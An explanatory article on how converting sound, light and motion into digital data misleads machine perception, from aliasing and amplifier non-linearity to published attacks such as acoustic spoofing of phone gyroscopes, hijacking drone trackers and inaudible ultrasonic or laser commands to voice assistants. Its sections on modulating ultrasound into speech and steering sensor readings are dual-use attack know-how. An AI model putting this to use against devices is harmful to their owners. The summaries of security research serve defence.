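# Sensory dissonance: how digitising sound, images and radar can mislead machine perception

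## How a physical signal becomes numbers

In machine perception, a computer uses sensor data to work out what is happening in the physical world. For example, a phone recognises words in speech, and a car detects pedestrians in a camera image. The software receives a list of numbers, which a sensor produces by turning a physical quantity such as sound or light into a voltage, measuring that voltage at separate moments and rounding each measurement. Each step loses some information, and some steps add features that were not in the original signal.

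Sensory dissonance here means a mismatch, caused by the conversion itself, between a machine's digital data and what was physically present. In hearing research, the term also means the roughness of close tones beating against each other, which the review *Roughness perception* places at about 20 to 300 beats per second. The meaning used here is close to a concept in computer security, the out-of-band signal injection attack, which Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define as a manipulation that causes a mismatch between a true physical property and its digitised version. Sensory dissonance is broader because it needs no attacker; a circuit that misreads a hostile signal will misread noise from a pump in the same way.

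### Along the signal chain

When a 7 kHz tone reaches a small microphone, the first part to respond is the transducer, which turns a physical quantity into an electrical signal. A thin diaphragm moves with the air pressure, and its movement changes a voltage. In *Sensor Security*, Barua and Al Faruque (2022) write the output of any transducer as a constant times a function of the physical input. The function is linear for a Hall sensor, which measures magnetic fields, and exponential for some temperature sensors.

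Some information has already been lost by this point. A single microphone produces one voltage at any instant, so it captures the direction of the sound and the number of sources only indirectly. Light is a mixture of many wavelengths, and a colour camera reduces the mixture to three numbers, for red, green and blue. Different mixtures can give identical numbers, an effect called metamerism. *Limitations of Data-Driven Spectral Reconstruction* (2024) describes such pairs as relatively rare in everyday surroundings, though many uses of spectral imaging depend on telling them apart.

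The voltage from the transducer is weak, so an amplifier enlarges it. An ideal amplifier would only multiply its input x by a constant. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of sensor vulnerabilities, gives a real amplifier's output as a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …, where a₁x is the useful part. The squared term causes most of the trouble. Squaring a pure tone produces a steady voltage and a tone at twice the frequency. Squaring the sum of two tones also produces a tone at their difference frequency, so inputs at 30 and 31 kHz, both too high for people to hear, leave a (usually faint) 1 kHz tone in the circuit.

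The signal then passes through a low-pass filter, which weakens frequencies above a chosen cutoff. The order of the stages matters here because the filter can weaken the 30 and 31 kHz tones but not the 1 kHz tone, which is already a voltage like the one a real 1 kHz sound would have caused.

The analogue-to-digital converter (ADC) then holds the voltage still for an instant, compares it with a set of reference levels and records the number of the nearest one. It repeats this at the sampling rate. The converter contains amplifiers of its own and diodes that protect it from static discharge, and Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that both distort the signal. New frequencies can therefore appear even after the filter.

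Preprocessing is whatever software does between the stored recording and the input of an AI model, such as resampling audio or shrinking an image. In a colour camera, software is needed even earlier, to produce the picture, because each pixel sits behind a filter and measures only one colour. The software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, so two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary digital photograph are estimates.

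In *Beyond Bayer*, Khan and Gauch (2026) roughly estimated how much this chain reduces a network's accuracy. They trained a network to label every pixel of street scenes, once on clean images and once on images passed through a simulated camera with colour filters, noise and a converter. They scored it by the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.640 to 0.604 on ordinary urban scenes, and from 0.737 to 0.665 on scenes with fog, night, rain and snow. The clean images were themselves photographs, so these figures exclude any losses from the original cameras.

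### Sampling and aliases

The converter records nothing between one measurement and the next. Whether that matters depends on how fast the signal can change, and the sampling theorem states exactly how. In Shannon's (1949) version, from *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, a signal's values at points 1/(2W) seconds apart determine it completely if it contains no frequencies above W cycles per second. Intuitively, such a signal can't move to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency. The signal can be rebuilt by placing a pulse of the form sin(x)/x at each sample, scaled to the sample's height, and adding up all the pulses.

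The Nyquist frequency is half the sampling rate. Modern statements of the sampling theorem require every frequency in the signal to be strictly below it, because a tone at exactly half the sampling rate can be zero at every sample.

Everything hangs on that condition. Shannon proved that only one signal *within the band* passes through a given set of samples. Outside the band there are infinitely many others. If a converter takes fs samples per second, a tone of frequency f appears in the record at

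|f − k·fs|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/fs.

Suppose the microphone's converter takes 10,000 samples per second and has no filter in front of it. For the 7 kHz tone, f/fs is 0.7, so k is 1 and the tone appears at |7 − 10| = 3 kHz. If the tone is a cosine, its value at sample n is cos(2π × 0.7n). Subtracting n whole turns from the angle doesn't change the value, and neither does reversing the angle's sign, so this equals cos(2π × 0.3n), the value of a 3 kHz tone at the same moment. The first six samples of either tone are 1, −0.309, −0.809, 0.809, 0.309 and −1. The two waves differ only between samples, where the converter takes no measurements.

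The false 3 kHz tone is called an alias, and the effect is called aliasing. Tones at 13, 17 and 23 kHz also appear as 3 kHz. A tone at exactly 10 kHz gives the same value at every sample, so the recording shows a constant. Images alias in the same way, but across distance instead of time. Stripes on a shirt that are too fine for the pixels appear as broad bands that aren't on the shirt.

Radio engineers use aliasing on purpose, since it doesn't always destroy information. A signal that lies entirely between 100 and 102 MHz can be recovered from samples taken at only 4 MHz, because the sampling theorem also holds for a band that starts above zero. The samples are identical to those of some signal near zero frequency, so the engineer can't tell the two apart from the samples alone. The engineer knows which one was sampled because a filter blocked everything outside the band.

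For an ordinary microphone or camera, an anti-aliasing filter makes the theorem's condition true. A perfect filter would pass everything below the Nyquist frequency and block everything above it, but nobody can build one because it would have to respond to a signal before the signal arrives. Real filters change from passing to blocking gradually, over a range of frequencies. CD audio keeps frequencies up to 20 kHz and has a Nyquist frequency of 22.05 kHz, so its filter has about 2 kHz in which to make this change. A more gradual filter would either weaken the highest wanted frequencies or let some aliases in. Designers often sample faster than they need to, which gives the filter a wider range in which to change.

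Even beyond the slope, the filter never blocks a signal completely, as Xiao and colleagues stress. If it cuts an interfering signal to a thousandth of its amplitude, but that signal began a thousand times stronger than the wanted one, the two reach the converter at equal strength. A digital filter can't remove the alias later, because by then it has the same frequency as legitimate signals.

A camera's anti-aliasing filter deliberately blurs the image slightly, typically with two layers of crystal that split each point of light into four. But when Khan and Gauch let their system learn its own lens blur, the score on the urban scenes dropped by 0.020, and they prove that in their model blur can only lose information. The model behind the proof has no sampling step, though, so it contains no aliasing for the blur to prevent. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether an anti-aliasing filter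 prevents enough aliasing to justify the information it loses.

### Rounding and clipping

Quantisation rounds each measurement to one of a limited number of levels. An 8-bit converter has 2⁸ = 256 levels, so over a range of 1 volt each step is about 3.9 millivolts. Readings of 0.499 and 0.501 volts are both recorded as level 128, so a small vibration between those two values appears as a flat line.

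Rounding moves each measurement by at most half a step. If the errors spread evenly over that range, their root-mean-square size (a kind of average) is the step divided by √12, or 1.1 millivolts here. In *Quantization Noise*, a tutorial from the chip maker Analog Devices, Man compares this error with the largest sine wave that fits the converter's range. For an ideal converter with b bits, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 6.02b + 1.76 decibels, so eight bits give about 50 decibels and sixteen give about 98. Each extra bit adds about 6.02 decibels because it halves the step.

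Those are best-case figures, because the sine wave in the derivation fills the whole range. A sound with a hundredth of that amplitude has a signal-to-noise ratio 40 decibels lower, or about 10 decibels for the 8-bit converter. Man also assumes that the rounding error is unrelated to the signal, and says this is usually true above 6 bits, as long as the signal's frequency doesn't divide exactly into the sampling rate. The assumption fails when a faint signal crosses only two or three steps. The error then repeats with the signal and can look like structure in it.

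The converter records any input beyond its range as its highest or lowest level, so the 1-volt converter outputs 255 for both 1.1 volts and 5 volts. This is called clipping, or saturation. It can also happen earlier in the chain, because an amplifier's output can't exceed its supply voltage and the material in a light sensor can generate only so much charge. Barua and Al Faruque note that the exact input can't be recovered from a saturated signal.

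Clipping both sides of a wave equally also adds harmonics, which are multiples of the original frequency. Xiao and colleagues explain that clipping one side more than the other shifts the average too. For example, if a fast wave swings evenly around zero and an amplifier cuts off only the tops, the average falls below zero. If a low-pass filter follows, it removes the wave but passes the average. The record then contains a small, steady negative reading, with no flat tops to show that clipping occurred. If the clipping happens after the anti-aliasing filter instead, any harmonics above the Nyquist frequency will alias.

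### Many situations, one record

In the sampling, rounding and clipping examples, conversion gives the same record for many different physical signals, such as 7 kHz and 3 kHz, 0.499 and 0.501 volts, or 1.1 and 5 volts. Some of this is unavoidable because physical objects are continuous and, as *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) puts it, any measurement projects them onto a finite set of detectors. Engineers rely on the lost detail being irrelevant to the task, and it usually is.

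If the lost detail was relevant, no later step can recover it. Shannon noted that when two messages correspond to the same signal, the receiver cannot determine which one the sender meant. Likewise, when two situations produce the same record, software whose only input is that record has no basis for treating them differently, however large or well trained it is.

A network's output can't carry more information about a scene than the sensor's measurement did. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory that Khan and Gauch apply to cameras. Let s be the true labels of a scene, y the sensor's measurement and ŝ the network's output. The inequality states that I(ŝ; s) ≤ I(y; s), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

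Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turn the argument into a bound on error. They consider all the realistic scenes that could have produced a given record, allowing for noise. If two of those scenes lie a distance D apart, any single answer must be at least D/2 away from one of them. The bound applies to any method of producing the answer, so some of the convincing false details in AI-restored images come from the measurement, though people tend to blame the network.

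They used handwritten digits as a test case, shrinking images from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and training networks to restore the originals. In the first 100 test images, they found no false details when the small images were free of noise, some when they added a little noise, and more when they added more. The noise-free images were enough to recover the originals because no two digits in the collection shrank to exactly the same small image, even though shrinking discards most of the pixel values and countless conceivable images share each small version. With noise, similar digits could produce the same small image, and rounding can have the same effect.

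An image can contain false details without looking damaged. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of software that reconstructs accelerated MRI scans. Image quality held steady or improved in 95.7% of the sequences, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of them.

*One Photon, Many Worlds* (2026) describes how ambiguity shrinks as a single-photon camera records more frames. With very few frames, many images are equally likely. About 20 to 50 frames are enough to identify the digit in view, but fine detail takes around 1,000. While the image is still ambiguous, a network trained to minimise squared error outputs the average of the candidates, which may resemble none of them.

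Knowledge from outside the record can help decide between two explanations, and Bayes' rule gives the exact amount. The odds between them after a measurement are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more probable the data are under one explanation than the other. When both produce the same record, that factor is 1. So if 3 kHz tones are a thousand times more common than 7 kHz tones in a factory, the odds after the measurement are still a thousand to one, based entirely on prior knowledge of the factory. Relying on such knowledge usually works well, and Shannon noted that some messages are so improbable that one can in a sense neglect them. It fails when somebody installs a new pump that hums at 7 kHz, or when an attacker picks the improbable case because it is improbable.

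Adding a second converter that runs at 11 kHz makes it possible to distinguish the 7 kHz tone from a real 3 kHz tone, because the second converter would record the first at 4 kHz and the other at 3 kHz. Some ambiguity remains. A 37 kHz tone, for example, would produce the same two readings as the 7 kHz tone, and can be ruled out only by assuming that it is unlikely or has been filtered out.

*Sensor-Conditioned Representation Learning via Scene-Relevant Observation Quotients* (2026) also points out that drifting gain, calibration errors or interference can change the raw data while the scene stays the same. A change in the data is therefore weak evidence of a change in the world unless we know how stable the sensor is.

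### Signals that the sensor was not meant to measure

Xiao and colleagues classify sensor errors by the input signal. A sensor's intended, or in-band, mapping is the conversion it was designed to make, such as a microphone turning sound between 20 Hz and 20 kHz into a recording. An out-of-range signal is the right physical kind but has the wrong strength or frequency, such as ultrasound at a microphone, or light bright enough to saturate a camera. A cross-field signal is the wrong physical kind and enters through an unintended energy conversion. For example, laser light of varying brightness can heat a microphone, causing movement that produces a voltage. Sound can shake the tiny moving mass inside an accelerometer if it matches the mass's natural frequency. Wires act as antennas for radio waves, most strongly when their length is near a quarter of the wavelength.

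"Out-of-band" covers both out-of-range and cross-field signals, although some earlier authors used it for frequency alone. Real cases often involve both. Sound enters an accelerometer as a cross-field signal, but the resulting voltage may change too fast for the converter and alias, which is an out-of-range effect. Amplifiers are also known to drift with temperature, but Xiao and colleagues found no attack that exploits this.

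They also argue that ordinary testing misses most of this. Manufacturers check accuracy with in-band signals, tests for electromagnetic interference cover limited frequency ranges, and datasheets don't list the unintended responses. Because the taxonomy comes from security research, it leaves out the losses of a sensor in normal use, such as rounding and metamerism, which need no out-of-band signal.

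A transducer does not mark signals as genuine. Barua and Al Faruque express the output under attack as the response to the real input plus the fake one, which merge before they are measured. Cryptography can protect the numbers as they travel between chips, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen observe that it can't authenticate the measurement. Whether a false reading leads to a wrong action depends on the rest of the system, which Xiao and colleagues examine separately.

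Physical adversarial examples are a different problem. They are objects designed to make an AI model misinterpret them, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a model classify it as another sign. The camera records the stickers accurately, and a person viewing the stored image will see a stop sign with stickers on it. The error is in the model, and Xiao and colleagues exclude these attacks because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. The same distinction applies to simpler sensors when someone really changes the temperature or pressure being measured. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen do not count holding a flame to a temperature sensor as an out-of-band attack, and Barua and Al Faruque exclude changing a room's pressure by switching the ventilation.

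A workable test for sensory dissonance is whether an ideal sensor, free of aliasing, rounding, clipping and unintended sensitivities, would have recorded the same thing. Fake pulses aimed at a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of its own laser light, are a borderline case. Xiao and colleagues exclude them as in-band because the lidar is built to detect that light. An ideal detector would also register the pulse, and the error only arises when the lidar converts the pulse's arrival time into a distance.

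## How motion sensors record fast vibration as slow movement

A phone's accelerometer measures acceleration and its gyroscope measures rotation. Both are usually micromechanical (MEMS) devices, whose moving parts fit on a chip. Inside an accelerometer, springs hold a tiny mass. When the phone accelerates, the mass lags behind until the stretched springs pull it along. The acceleration is kd/m, where k is the stiffness of the springs, d is the displacement of the mass and m is its mass. The displacement changes an electrical capacitance, and a circuit turns that change into a voltage.

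A gyroscope keeps its mass vibrating back and forth. If the chip turns at a rate ω while the mass moves at velocity v, the mass undergoes a sideways Coriolis acceleration of up to 2ωv. The circuit calculates ω from the mass's sideways displacement.

If the mass and springs naturally vibrate at 5 kHz, gravity shifts the mass by only about 10 nanometres. Sound can also shift the mass, and the circuit responds to the displacement whatever caused it.

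### From sound to false movement

Most sounds barely move the sensor's mass, but when a sound is near the mass's resonant frequency, each wave adds to the motion left by earlier waves and the vibration grows. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, put the typical resonance at several kHz for accelerometers and above 19 kHz for gyroscopes, which is too high for most adults to hear.

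The false signal adds to the real one. In *WALNUT*, a 2017 study of accelerometers, Trippel, Weisse and colleagues checked this by shaking a sensor 70 times a second while switching a 2.9 kHz tone on and off. The output was the 70 Hz movement, with the false signal added whenever the tone was on.

An anti-aliasing filter should remove the tone, but in many of the accelerometers that Trippel and colleagues analysed, the tone still got through, probably because the resonance fell on the filter's slope, where signals are only partly blocked. Most of the accelerometers took fewer than 1,500 samples a second, so their Nyquist frequencies were below 750 Hz, while most of the resonances were above 2,500 Hz. A filter could therefore cut off well below most of the resonances and still pass the frequencies the sensor could record correctly. Tu and colleagues found that sound could still disturb many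 sensors whose datasheets listed analogue filters, and suspected that the makers had set the cutoff too high.

Makers could also raise the resonant frequency by using stiffer springs, but this would make the sensor less sensitive. Doubling the resonant frequency cuts the displacement for a given acceleration to a quarter.

Any tone that reaches the converter then aliases. At 200 samples a second, a 5,001 Hz vibration appears as a slow rocking motion that repeats once a second, and a 5,000 Hz vibration appears as a constant reading. The value of that reading depends on where in the cycle the samples fall, so the same tone can produce a large positive reading, a large negative one or zero.

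A constant false reading usually does more harm than a fluctuating one. Software finds a phone's heading by adding up the gyroscope's readings over time, so the positive and negative halves of an oscillation cancel. A constant error of 0.1 radians per second adds up to nearly a full turn in a minute. In an accelerometer, a constant false sideways reading of a tenth of gravity looks like a tilt of about 6 degrees.

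### Why the false reading drifts

A constant reading requires the tone to be an exact multiple of the sampling rate, and no clock keeps perfect time. Tu and colleagues proved a short theorem about what happens when the clock drifts. They write the frequency of the tone as

F = n·Fs + ε,

where Fs is the sampling rate, n is a whole number and ε, which lies between −Fs/2 and Fs/2, is the frequency of the alias. A negative ε means that the alias runs through its cycle in the opposite direction. If the sampling rate changes by Δ while the tone stays the same, then F = n(Fs + Δ) + ε′, so the new alias frequency is

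ε′ = ε − n·Δ.

The converter multiplies its clock error by n. In one example, a converter running at 200 samples a second measures a 20,000 Hz tone. Here n is 100 and ε, the tone's offset from the nearest multiple of the sampling rate, is 0, so the reading is constant. If the sampling rate rises by 0.01 Hz, the nearest multiple becomes 100 × 200.01 = 20,001 Hz, and ε becomes −1 Hz. This clock error of 0.005% makes the reading swing from one extreme to the other and back every second.

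At exactly 200 samples a second, the tone completes 100 cycles between one sample and the next. At 200.01 samples a second, it completes about 99.995, so each sample falls a two-hundredth of a cycle earlier in the tone's cycle than the one before. After 200 samples, or about a second, the samples have moved through a whole cycle.

When ε starts at zero, a clock error moves the alias by n·Δ, which equals F multiplied by the clock's fractional error, whatever the sampling rate. The same percentage error therefore moves the alias of a 20 kHz tone four times as far as that of a 5 kHz tone. This makes a false reading harder to hold steady in a gyroscope, which responds to the higher tone, than in an accelerometer.

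Real clocks drift by more than the example assumes. Tu and colleagues tracked the gyroscope in an iPhone 5 for three hours, and the multiple of its sampling rate nearest the resonance varied over a range of about 10 Hz. It usually changed by less than 1 Hz in a minute or two, and tended to fall as the phone ran, possibly because the phone was warming up. An error of 0.25 Hz is enough to take a reading from its peak to zero in one second.

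### Early demonstrations

Researchers already knew that sound could disable gyroscopes, and in 2015 Son and colleagues had used it to crash a drone. Trippel and colleagues tested whether sound could also make an accelerometer report chosen values. They played loud sound from a speaker 10 cm away from two copies of each of 20 models, made by five manufacturers. Fifteen models (75%) gave fluctuating false readings, thirteen (65%) gave constant ones, and some gave both. Only three models showed no effect, all of them automotive sensors from the same manufacturer. Trippel and colleagues note that most of the unaffected sensors were physically larger. Both copies of every model behaved alike, so the weakness came from the design rather than from faulty chips.

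The researchers traced the two kinds of false reading to different circuits. The fluctuating readings came from tones that passed through the filter and aliased, and tuning the sound could hold them constant for a while. Digital accelerometers sampled at slightly irregular moments, so this lasted only 1 or 2 seconds. It lasted tens of seconds on analogue accelerometers connected to a converter with a more precise clock, which made them easier to mislead.

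Lopsided clipping in the amplifier produced the other kind of constant reading by shifting the signal's average. This reading doesn't depend on aliasing, so clock errors don't disturb it, and Trippel and colleagues could maintain it indefinitely.

Some products can be misled without fine control of the vibration. A Fitbit fitness tracker counted 2,100 steps in about 40 minutes while lying still, because a fluctuating reading was enough to register as walking. In another test, a music file played through a phone's own speaker changed the phone's accelerometer readings, and an app that steered a toy car by the phone's tilt drove the car in response to those readings.

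CISA's *MEMS Accelerometer Hardware Design Flaws (Update A)* (2017), a US government alert, reports that four of the five manufacturers confirmed the flaws. It adds that an attacker would probably have to be close to the device.

Tu and colleagues then turned to finished products, where the casing weakens the sound and an attacker can't see the sampling clock. They let the sensor's reading oscillate rather than trying to keep it constant, and changed the sound in step with it so that readings in one direction outweighed those in the other. A stationary iPhone 5 recorded 1,008 degrees of rotation in about 25 seconds.

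Of the 25 devices tested, 23 responded to sound. The researchers could steer the output of 17, including all six phones, a virtual-reality headset and several self-balancing vehicles. Two more allowed very limited control, and sound only disrupted the other four. The most sensitive device responded at 7.8 metres, but others responded only at very close range, and control worked at roughly a third to a half of the maximum response distance. The tests showed that the vehicles' motors responded to false readings, but the vehicles had no riders and their wheels were off the ground, so the tests did not show that someone could steer an occupied scooter.

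These attacks remain laboratory results. In their 2020 survey, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen noted that researchers had openly carried them out only in the laboratory. Later work has found more vulnerable products, and *Siren Song* (2025) reports successful attacks on the accelerometers in extended-reality headsets.

### Camera gimbals on drones

A false motion reading can also mislead a system whose camera is working properly. Many drones carry the camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that uses a gyroscope to cancel out the drone's movements. If the gyroscope registers a rotation that isn't happening, the gimbal turns the camera the other way. The camera still records what is in front of it, but it now points in the wrong direction.

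Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026), in *Banshee*, used the way motion sensors record fast vibration as slow movement to make a drone follow the wrong person. Tracking software assumes that a target moves only a little between frames. If the camera turns suddenly, somebody else may appear where the software expects its target.

The researchers first measured how the gimbals of two commercial drones responded to sound. At one frequency, the left-right axis of one gimbal responded about ten times as strongly as the other two axes. To compensate for the drifting clock, they monitored the gimbal and shifted the sound by half a cycle whenever the motion began to reverse. Meanwhile, a program estimated the drone camera's view and chose the turn most likely to move the tracker to the other target.

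The researchers tested five trackers in simulation with both gimbals, running 108 trials in each condition. They counted a switch only if the tracker stayed on the wrong target until the end of the trial. On average, the trackers switched targets in 75.0% of trials, and in 93.6% they either switched or lost their target.

The first of those figures is more informative. Without any sound, gusty wind made the SORT tracker lose its target in 75% of trials, so a lost target is weak evidence of an attack. Wind rarely caused a lasting switch, and the highest rate was 17.6%, for the KCF tracker.

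Trackers that recognise a target's appearance did worse than those relying mainly on motion. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, which use neural networks to compare image patches, switched to the wrong person in 83 to 97% of trials, compared with 56 to 69% for the two motion-based trackers. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN search near the target's last position, and when the wrong person appears there, recognising appearance helps them keep following that person.

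The physical trials used only one of the drones:

| Setting | Trials | Switched to wrong target | Switched or lost target |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a bench, vibration source attached to the gimbal | 50 | 78% | 98% |
| On a bench, sound through the air | 50 | 84% | 96% |
| In flight, vibration source attached to the gimbal | 10 | 60% | 80% |

Li and colleagues report overall rates of 79.1% and 95.5%, but 100 of the 110 trials took place on a bench. Six switches in the ten flights are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 30 to 85%. The flights do have the advantage of testing the drone's own tracking software, whose workings the researchers didn't know.

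Distance is the main limitation. The speaker in the bench trials was about 10 cm from the gimbal and produced around 110 decibels. In the flight tests, the drone carried the vibration source and an extra motion sensor while hovering at about 5 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that specialised emitters could work from beyond 100 metres, but they didn't test one, so they haven't shown that sound from the ground can divert a flying drone. The scenes were also simple, with two pedestrians about 3 metres apart and nobody else nearby. In simulation, doubling the camera's frame rate to 60 frames a second weakened the effect, because the view moved less between frames.

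### Vibration without an attacker

A drone's own motors and propellers can cause the same kind of error. *Measuring Vibration*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source autopilot ArduPilot, describes a fault that pilots call "the leans". The autopilot's estimate of which way is up goes wrong, so the drone tilts heavily while the pilot commands level flight. The documentation lists accelerometer aliasing as a frequent cause but gives no figures.

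The usual vibration check can also miss aliased vibration. ArduPilot calculates a vibration level from the accelerometer's samples after filtering out changes slower than about 5 Hz, which it treats as real movement of the drone. The filter would therefore largely remove a fast vibration that aliases to 1 Hz. The documentation instead recommends confirming the leans by comparing the tilt estimates from the autopilot's separate estimation systems, which should agree to within a few degrees.

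ArduPilot's *Managing Gyro Noise with the Dynamic Harmonic Notch Filters* tells users to eliminate aliased noise at the source, with better mounting or a more rigid frame, because a later filter can't remove it.

Faster sampling helps more with motor vibration than with ultrasound. PX4, another open-source autopilot, samples and filters at the sensor's full rate, commonly 8,000 times a second, according to its *filter tuning* guide. That puts the Nyquist frequency at 4 kHz, above much of the vibration from motors and propellers but far below a gyroscope's resonance. Even so, the faster rate leaves fewer frequencies that can be recorded as slow movement. At 200 samples a second, every tone is recorded as 100 Hz or less. At 8,000, this happens only to tones within 100 Hz of a multiple of 8 kHz, about one fortieth of the range, and a digital filter can remove most of the others.

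Strong vibration can also cause errors without aliasing. Hexagon's *Inertial Navigation Systems and Vibration*, a manufacturer's technical note, lists aliasing and clipping as well as rectification, in which vibration shifts the average reading. ArduPilot's *Vibration Failsafe* warns that clipping can leave a drone unable to control its climb rate and, in severe cases, make it climb rapidly.

Ordinary speech also leaves aliases in motion sensors, though these are usually harmless. In *WearID*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2020) found traces of speech in readings from smartwatches that took about 200 samples a second, when the wearer's mouth was within roughly 25 cm. They used these traces to check who was giving commands to a voice assistant. Their software converted the assistant's microphone recording into the aliased form that the watch should have recorded, then compared this with the watch's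 actual readings. It verified genuine commands with 99.8% accuracy under normal conditions.

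## How microphones record inaudible sound as speech

Microphones can record ultrasound, which is too high for people to hear, as ordinary speech, even if the filter and the converter work perfectly. The false sound arises before the filter, in the microphone and its amplifier. In the accelerometers in the previous section, the sound was still a fast vibration when it reached the filter, so a better filter could have kept out most of the false movement.

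### What the squared term adds

For an input x, microphones, like amplifiers, produce a useful output, a₁x, plus a squared term, a₂x². Engineers call any departure from a₁x non-linearity. Doubling the amplitude of a sound doubles the useful part but quadruples the squared term, so the squared term is negligible for quiet sounds but matters for loud ones.

A line of algebra shows where the difference tone described earlier comes from. If A and B are the angles of two equally loud tones, at 25 and 26 kHz, the square of their sum is

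(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(B − A).

The last term is a 1 kHz tone, the only one of the four new tones low enough to pass the low-pass filter.

To do the same with speech, the loudness of an ultrasonic tone has to rise and fall with the waveform of a voice. If m is that waveform and f is the frequency of the tone, the sound is (1 + m) cos(2πft), and the squared term becomes

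a₂(1 + m)² cos²(2πft) = a₂(½ + m + ½m²) + components near 2f.

The m on the right is the voice, back at its normal frequencies. The ½m² term distorts it somewhat, and the filter removes the components near 2f. Some simple AM radios deliberately recover a broadcast in much the same way. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) uses the same algebra as the first attacks of 2017.

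Filtering can't remove the voice once it has been recovered, because it then has the same frequencies as real speech. Faster sampling can't help either, since no aliasing is involved. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) played a 20 kHz tone whose amplitude varied 2,000 times a second and found a 2 kHz tone at the output of the microphone component, before the separate amplifier. A filter between those two parts would therefore come too late to remove some of the false signal.

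The recovered speech is distorted but recognisable. Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" once from normal playback and once from ultrasound, then scored each recording's distortion relative to the original. Speech recognition usually works at scores below 8. The normal recording scored 3.1 and the ultrasound recording scored 7.6.

Accidental interference is much less serious than an attack. Two ultrasonic devices running near each other could leave a tone in a recording, but words appear only if somebody has encoded them in the ultrasound. Some people use the effect to protect their privacy. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Ultrasonic Microphone Jammer* (2019) describes devices that play ultrasound so that nearby microphones record noise over a conversation.

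### The first attacks on voice assistants

Zhang and colleagues tested seven speech-recognition systems, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now, on 16 models of phone, tablet, computer, watch, smart speaker and car. With the assistant already listening, 15 of the 16 recognised every word of an inaudible command. The exception, the iPhone 6 Plus, responded only to the wake phrase, and only from 2 cm away.

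Commands worked from 175 cm away on an iPhone 4s and 165 cm on an Amazon Echo, but on half of the models they worked only within 30 cm or not at all. The range differed widely among iPhones running the same assistant but was similar for two iPhone SEs, which suggests that it depended mainly on the audio hardware.

Background noise interfered more with longer phrases. On an Apple Watch, "Hey Siri" worked every time in simulated office and café noise and 90% of the time in street noise. "Turn on airplane mode" worked every time in the office, 80% of the time in the café and 30% in the street.

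In a parallel study, *Inaudible Voice Commands*, Song and Mittal (2017) reached greater distances. An Android phone carried out all 50 commands from 3 metres, and an Amazon Echo carried out 40 of 50 from 2 metres. They attribute the Echo's shorter range to the plastic over its microphone. Increasing the loudspeaker's power by a factor of 2.6 increased the range of both devices by a factor of about 1.6. This is close to the square root of 2.6, the increase expected if the ultrasound had to reach the microphone at a fixed loudness.

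More power doesn't extend the range indefinitely, because loudspeakers are non-linear too. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) explains that a loudspeaker driven hard enough recovers the voice and plays it aloud. Spreading the signal over many loudspeakers allowed more power to be used before this happened, and by 2018 another group had reached a range of 7.6 metres.

### Whether current devices are still affected

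Fortune (2018) reported that Amazon had taken steps to secure its speaker and that Google's platform had features to mitigate such commands. Apple noted that an iPhone or iPad must be unlocked before Siri will open an app. This requirement limits what a false command can do, but the phone may still record it.

According to *CVE-2023-33248* (2023), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, second- and third-generation Echo Dots could accept commands sent between 16 and 22 kHz, and a substantial fraction of these commands succeeded.

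The most detailed recent results come from attacks through table tops. A small vibrating device under the table sends ultrasound through it to a phone on top, so objects between the two barely affect the attack. A 2020 version, SurfingAttack, failed on two phones. According to Sophos' *Siri and Google Assistant hacked in new ultrasonic attack*, the researchers thought those phones' materials had damped the vibration, and found that a tablecloth protected phones even better.

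*SUAD* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports another reason why commands failed. High frequencies travel through a table top faster than low ones. In its formula, speed is proportional to the square root of frequency, so a 24 kHz component travels about 10% faster than one at 20 kHz. Parts of the command therefore arrive at slightly different times, which smears the words.

When Liu and colleagues corrected for this in advance, the median success rate for waking the assistant was above 89.8% across six phones, compared with at most 74% for SurfingAttack. The median for carrying out commands was above 82.8%. Half of the commands still worked at 113 to 158 cm, depending on the table's material. Thick wood weakened the effect, and only about a third of commands worked through a 20 mm board. The researchers trained and tested their system on the same table materials, so it might do worse on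 an unfamiliar table.

The six phones included the Samsung Galaxy S24 and the Huawei Mate X6, both released in 2024. *MetaGuardian* (Ning, Wang and Tang, 2025) adds indirect evidence for other recent models. The study tested a protective cover and didn't report how often attacks succeeded on each device without the cover. However, an iPhone 14 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a Xiaomi 14 recorded an injected command so well that a detector misclassified it as real speech.

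Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sirens' Whisper* that near-ultrasound could still reach commercial and open-source language models as speech. The weakness has therefore persisted despite newer recognition software, as expected if the fault is in the microphone. However, they tested only selected devices under controlled conditions and did not estimate how many phones in use are affected.

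### Light and radio waves

Microphones also respond to light, so they can record a laser beam as speech. Sugawara and colleagues varied a laser's brightness to match a voice waveform, and the microphone produced a matching signal. Light no stronger than a laser pointer's was enough to control many smart speakers. The attack worked through closed windows and from up to 110 metres away, the longest distance the researchers could safely test, but it needs a clear line of sight to the microphone.

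The laser doesn't depend on the squared term, because its brightness already varies at the frequencies of speech. A detector that checks only for the ½m² distortion may therefore miss the laser signal.

Radio waves entering through the wiring vary far too fast to resemble speech, but non-linear parts of the circuit, including those inside the converter, can recover a voice from them. The converter's input stage often does little to block them. *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks* (Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen, 2019) lists one converter that takes at most 40,000 samples a second but passes signals up to about 2.7 MHz.

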